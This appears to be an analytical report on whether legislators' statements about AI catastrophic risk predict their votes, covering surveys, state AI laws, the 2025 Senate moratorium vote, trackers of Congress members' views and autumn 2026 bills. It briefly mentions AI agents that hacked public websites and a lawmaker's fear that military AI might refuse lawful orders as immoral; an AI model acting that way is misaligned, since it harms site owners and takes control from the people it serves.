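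The average estimate of the risk rose by 6.4 points. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Sixty-one percent gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

People who said they had known little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. Those who had heard a great deal moved by 3, and the ten self-described experts moved down by 4, though only two of them changed their answers. This fits the idea that earlier exposure weakens a message, which would be encouraging for anyone briefing legislators who know little about AI. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only afterwards, so people whose views had just shifted may have underestimated how much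 they had known.

The surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain the change. That is an advantage over ControlAI's figures, which cover many months. But Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and without a comparison group, he and Kestin can't rule out that people gave higher answers because they had just heard him speak and could guess what he hoped for. They also don't know whether the change lasted until the next morning. Forty people answered only the first survey, perhaps because the talk hadn't persuaded them. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise falls to about 4.4 points.

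Even among legislators, a 6-point rise in an anonymous answer may not make anyone more likely to sign something. ControlAI could still copy the first survey by asking parliamentarians before each briefing whether they would support the statement. Some would evidently say yes, since a few have signed before the meeting began.

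## From what legislators say to how they vote

A legislator can warn that AI might cause a catastrophe without ever having to vote on a bill about it. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) counted 181 AI bills in state legislatures between 2018 and 2022. They found only 32 recorded votes on final passage, so more than four in five bills apparently never reached one. States enacted 27 of the 181.

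### The steps from a statement to a vote

Leaders can stop a bill without anyone voting against it, a power political scientists call agenda control. A committee chair can decline to hold a hearing, and a speaker or majority leader can keep the bill off the floor. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems. The Senate sent it to the commerce committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). Almost a year later, the two senators were still asking leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

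General statements are easy to make because they leave out the parts that people disagree about. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, called AI "serious" and said that it must be "done safely", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He added that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to and didn't need the government to tell them. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded that Congress act immediately. Both men would probably have given the same answer to a survey asking whether AI should be carefully managed.

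A bill also attracts opposition from companies, which have little reason to fight a senator's expression of concern but will fight a clause that makes them liable for damage. Their lobbying probably has more effect on Republicans than on Democrats. When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators in 2021–22 whom policymakers should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on the ethics of AI and on security and competitiveness.

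Party pressure can discourage members who are worried about AI from voting for regulation. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". A Republican who worries about this can say so in an interview, but voting for strict regulation would put her on record against him.

Amendments may change a bill before anyone votes on it. Many members of Congress who want federal safety rules disagree about whether those rules should replace state laws. A Democrat who has promised to support safety testing might vote against a testing bill if an amendment would cancel her own state's AI law. Congress also often combines many subjects in one bill, so members may vote on it for reasons unrelated to AI.

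### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A message about catastrophic risk raises the share of legislators who say they support a safety bill by 10 percentage points. A quarter of the legislators it moved would also change their vote from no to yes. There is a 10 percent chance that leaders will hold a vote.

change if there is a vote = 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 points

expected change = 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 points

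In a chamber of 100, the message would lead ten more members to endorse the bill in a survey. But the bill would come to a vote only one time in ten, and the message would then change two or three votes, so the expected gain is a quarter of one vote.

The calculation assumes that:

- The 10 points are a real effect that lasts until the vote.
- The message changes votes only among members whose stated position it changed, and it drives nobody to vote no.
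- The bill that reaches the floor is still the one that members said they supported.
- The message doesn't affect the chance that leaders hold a vote.

Nobody knows whether a quarter is realistic. To find out, researchers would need to match legislators' survey answers to their later votes, but those who have surveyed officials on AI promised anonymity or reported only totals. The table shows how the expected change, in percentage points, depends on the two invented numbers.

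| Share of moved members who change their vote | 10% chance of a vote | 50% chance | Certain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| All | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Even if every member who changed her stated position also changed her vote, the expected change would be only 1 point when a vote is unlikely. The experiments with constituents' calls and emails measured votes directly, so their results don't depend on a guess about how many members act on what they say. But the researchers studied bills that reached a vote, so the results don't apply to a bill stuck in committee.

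The last assumption is probably the least realistic. If 55 of 100 members already support a bill that needs a simple majority, but the leader will probably not schedule a vote, two or three more supporters would not affect the outcome. But a message that raised the chance of a vote from 10 to 15 percent would raise the bill's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, even if no member changed sides.

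### Five votes in three states

The best evidence on how concern about AI relates to votes comes from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, where Jacobson and her colleagues followed AI laws from committee to final passage. In their national survey, 73 percent of officials called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties, but the votes on these laws were much less uniform.

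| Law | What it did | Main problem in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened the data and documents behind pretrial risk software to the public | Transparency, after a dispute about bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews | Privacy and transparency | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who rely only on AI to select people for in-person interviews report applicants' race and ethnicity | Racial bias | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
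| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted government use of facial recognition and paused purchases by police and schools | Several, including racial bias | Republicans split |

Idaho's law covered software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, Representative Hartgen disputed that the racial bias existed, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers said the existing bail system was a more serious source of unfairness than a theoretical problem with algorithms. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then shifted his argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant. The bill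 narrowly passed the committee. Legislators removed the requirement to prove a lack of bias, and both chambers passed the remaining bill with no votes against.

Legislators agreed on the final bill partly because they had removed the parts they disagreed on. A legislator could also vote yes out of fear of secret software, loyalty to a local industry or a wish to avoid another lawsuit against the state. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, helped draft and amend the bill. Its members lose business when courts use software to release defendants without bail. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union reminded the committee that the state had been sued over Medicaid decisions based on algorithms, which interested some of the sceptics.

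Illinois is a closer comparison because both of its laws dealt with AI in hiring. In 2019 the House labour committee approved the notification bill without debate, and a Republican on the floor praised it as a "personal protection bill". The 2021 law required more, although it had no enforcement provisions. A Republican supporter, Representative Wheeler, described it as "dipping our toe in the water", while opponents called the reporting an unacceptable burden on small businesses. The problem had changed from privacy to racial bias, and the policy tool from notification to reporting, so the votes can't show which change put some Republicans off.

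Jacobson and colleagues conclude that Republicans and Democrats agree most easily on light rules and on new, technical problems such as software that nobody can inspect. Agreement breaks down when a bill concerns a subject that already divides the parties, especially race.

Colorado doesn't fit the part about light rules. Its 2021 insurance law was light, since insurers tested themselves and faced no enforcement, yet it split the legislature along party lines. The 2022 facial recognition law was much stricter, and some of the insurance law's loudest opponents voted for it. The difference may be due to who took part in the hearings. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the insurance bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics took part. At the facial recognition hearings,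 all six academic witnesses supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade group and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. A representative of the police chiefs' association wanted a pause until there were clear rules.

This account is plausible, but five votes are too few to separate the effects of the problem, the policy tool, the witnesses and the industry. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so they missed any that failed because of party conflict. In Illinois and Colorado, Democrats held the majority and could pass the bills alone, so a Republican there could vote no as a gesture, knowing that the bill would pass anyway.

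The cases suggest that "the harms frame" is too broad a category for advocates to use in predicting votes. Messages about secret algorithms and racist algorithms both describe present harms, but in Idaho the first won over legislators who had rejected the second. Loss of control over AI is also a new, technical problem not clearly associated with either party, so by the same reasoning it would have been a good candidate for bipartisan cooperation in 2019, but it is a worse one now that a president has called it a hoax.

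### Party and the type of bill

Parinandi and colleagues looked for the same pattern across all the roll calls they could find from 2019 to 2022. Two coders classified each AI bill as consumer protection if it aimed to guard the public against misuse or discrimination, or to promote equal opportunity. They put everything else, mostly economic development, in a second group. Consumer protection resembles the harms frame and economic development resembles the competitiveness frame, but the coders had no category for catastrophic risk.

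In the statistical model, which also accounted for ideology, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on consumer-protection bills (84 percent versus 99.8 percent). The model showed no clear party difference on the other bills. Republicans were an estimated 2 points more likely to vote yes on those, with a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

An 84 percent chance of a Republican yes vote does not necessarily show broad agreement, because leaders mostly bring bills to the floor when they expect them to pass. Bills that Republicans strongly opposed and could block never appear in the data.

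The 16-point gap may also depend heavily on Colorado's insurance law. If Republicans cast a third of the 1,710 votes on consumer-protection bills, the gap amounts to about 90 votes. Colorado had 39 Republican legislators in 2021, so that law alone could account for about two fifths of the gap. The data also include the two Illinois laws and Colorado's facial recognition law, so this study and the case studies partly cover the same votes.

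AI votes became more partisan over the four years, and by 2022 the average AI roll call divided the parties more than the average roll call on other subjects. This trend is fragile because it rests on 32 votes and the estimate is only about twice its standard error. It is still notable that the parties' votes on AI were moving apart while their survey answers showed almost equal concern.

Events unrelated to AI can also affect whether a bill passes, even after a message has persuaded a legislator. States were less likely to enact AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators did not want to look indifferent to jobs. The pandemic may be a simpler explanation, because in 2020 it raised unemployment and cut many legislative sessions short.

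### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The vote is very little evidence of whether senators take the dangers of AI seriously, though advocates could easily cite it as proof that nearly all of them do.

The House version of the bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied a similar pause to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter pause with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, but then withdrew from the deal and offered an amendment to strike the whole provision.

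Senators had many reasons to support her amendment. Some wanted to protect state laws on child safety, or Tennessee's law against imitating musicians' voices. Conservatives could object to the federal government overruling the states, and senators from rural states could worry about their broadband money. Democrats opposed the whole bill and were glad to remove part of it. Once the provision was certain to lose, its remaining supporters had nothing to gain by defending it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

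A vote is evidence of what legislators believe only if those with different beliefs vote differently. Suppose that 40 of the 100 senators were seriously worried about an AI catastrophe. If Tillis, the only senator who didn't vote yes, was one of them, then 39 of the 99 who voted yes were worried, or 39.4 percent. If he wasn't, the share was 40.4 percent. Knowing that a senator voted yes therefore changes the estimated chance that the senator was worried by less than one percentage point.

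The House vote on the same bill was just as uninformative. In May 2025 the House passed the version with the ten-year moratorium by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. It would be a mistake to count the 215 House members as opponents of AI regulation or the 99 senators as supporters.

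The vote did not settle the issue of state laws either. In September 2026, over a year later, the Trump administration still wanted federal rules to override state ones. NPR reports that House Republican leaders such as Steve Scalise had expressed support for broad bans on state regulation.

### Counting what members of Congress say

Because votes on catastrophic risk are rare, several people have tried to measure the views of members of Congress from their statements. For *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), Zephaniah Roe used Anthropic's model Claude to search the web for every member's statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people), how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

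Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. There was no obvious difference between the parties, although most of the members most worried about a threat to humanity were Democrats. Roe lists 21 members and describes seven as mainly or only concerned with beating China. Convincing a legislator that AI will soon be extremely powerful may therefore lead her to support building it faster.

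In November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) introduced a second tracker, which gives members letter grades. By Amram's count, 42 senators (42 percent) and 120 House members (28 percent) in the next Congress have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously, which earns an A or a B. Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and made a few changes, but he checked the House less thoroughly.

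For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a journalist found enough material to classify the views of 256 members, for example as positive or mixed. The journalist emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and another 38 sent statements, which the journalist used to adjust the categories. The results differed sharply by party.

| Tracker | Who did the grading | What it measured | Main result |
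|---|---|---|---|
| Roe, January 2026 | Two AI models, with spot checks | Belief in AGI, fear for humanity, focus on China | About 20 members take AGI seriously |
| NOTUS | A journalist, with replies from 48 members | General attitude to AI | Strikingly partisan |
| Amram, November 2026 | Claude, with human checks mainly in the Senate | Statements about catastrophic risk | 42 senators and 120 House members at A or B |

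The January and November trackers measured different things on different scales, and the November one covers a newly elected Congress, so their figures don't show that concern rose eightfold in ten months. For example, a member who worries about an AI-designed virus but doesn't believe in AGI would count in November but not in January. Some of the increase is probably real, because members said a great deal about AI in September.

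Roe calls the scores noisy, and NOTUS describes its own method as "inherently subjective". The main problem is deciding what a quote means, which checking the quotes doesn't solve. A senator who posts every day also has many more chances to say something alarming than a quiet colleague who may be more worried.

Even accurate grades would predict votes poorly. A commenter on Roe's post who had recently started working in politics warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the 42 would be 18 short even if they all supported the same bill.

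Legislators who say they are worried about AI may well not support the same rules. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, published by the office of Representative Min, describes House members' varied worries. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal employees might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. A rule that made military AI more cautious would make McGuire's problem worse.

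### Congress in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The episode was a very prominent test of the catastrophic-risk frame, but it had no comparison group.

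The surge may have had causes other than the warnings. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, links members' interest to recent cyber incidents that raised fears of losing control of advanced models. When Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, they cited groups of AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Some members may have reacted to the hacking, or to an election less than two months away, rather than to Coxon.

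By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The proposals that got the most attention had little in common:

| Proposal | Main backers | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal evaluation of advanced AI | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in 2025, no vote scheduled |
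| A "kill switch" that lets people shut down AI systems | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) in the House | Introduced, no vote scheduled |
| A separate kill switch bill | Kennedy (R) in the Senate | About to be introduced |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | Announced |
| A broad regulatory framework, the Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | No vote scheduled |
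| Rules on catastrophic risks such as biological or nuclear threats | Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R), Thune (R) | Under negotiation |
| Protection for residents from the costs of data centres | House Republican leaders | Due for a House vote |

Only the last of these had a scheduled vote. It dealt with electricity bills, as St. George (2026) explains in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals.

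Johnson controlled the House schedule and planned no wider action on AI before a six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked him to keep the House in session until it passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In the Senate, the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut" by 16 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). At the end of September, a measure on electricity costs was still the only one that Congress could plausibly pass before November, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

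Republican leaders were one obstacle. Another was that Democrats, NPR reported, seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. A Democrat who wanted a strong law could reasonably prefer to write it in 2027. This makes a missing vote hard to interpret, since it may reflect indifference, opposition or patience.

The extinction warning also put some people off. A senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about the subject. A tracker of positions would probably count this weak support as a yes.

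A search in early December 2026 found no report that either chamber had since voted on any of the safety bills in the table. In mid-November, Amram was hoping for action in 2027. After three months, the largest known surge of concern in Congress about AI catastrophe had produced many statements and proposals but apparently no roll-call vote on catastrophic risk. Congress spent half of that short period campaigning, so the absence of a vote is better evidence of delay than of failure.

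### What statements can still do

Advocates can reasonably reply that public statements may help long before a vote, when a law needs a bill, supporters and a place on the agenda. Statements may also make legislators less willing to vote against safety rules later, since opponents could then quote their words against them.

The evidence is strongest for an effect on what members propose. In the week after the warnings, Lieu promoted his kill switch bill again, and Sanders and Casar announced theirs. But members had already written several of the proposals, and the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, seem to have begun before the warnings. Sources told Semafor that the senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. They were probably right to rate it highly, since Thune was the only one of the three who could give it floor time. Statements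 seem to influence what members propose, but there is little sign yet that they change what leaders schedule.

Leadership elections may be one way to close the gap between what legislators say and how they vote. Amram gives an A to Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, and a B to Schumer. If the grades are informative, the leader's grade may matter more than those of several rank-and-file senators combined.

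The officemate effect in the experiment on veterans' bills gives some indirect support to the claim that statements recruit cosponsors, as do ControlAI's signatories, who introduced colleagues to the campaign. But AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists only one cosponsor for Hawley's bill, a Democrat. Both senators had spoken about AI risk often and in strong terms, yet no one else cosponsored the bill in its first weeks.

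No study shows that legislators' statements about AI bind them later, and the individual cases are mixed. Ted Lieu expressed alarm about AI in 2023, doubted the need for strict laws a year later, and was sponsoring a kill switch bill by 2026. His early statement may have kept him interested, or he may simply care about the subject as a computer scientist. Cruz fought for the moratorium on state AI laws and then voted to remove it, and the reversal seems to have done him little harm.

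If Amram keeps a dated copy of the November grades, anyone can run a better test in 2027 by comparing them with how the same senators vote on AI bills in the next Congress. The comparison should be within each party, because Democrats may both talk more about the risk and vote more often for regulation. The grades would then seem to predict votes even if they only reflected party. The test would also need a vote on a separate AI bill, since researchers could learn almost nothing from another 99–1 vote on a provision in a budget package.
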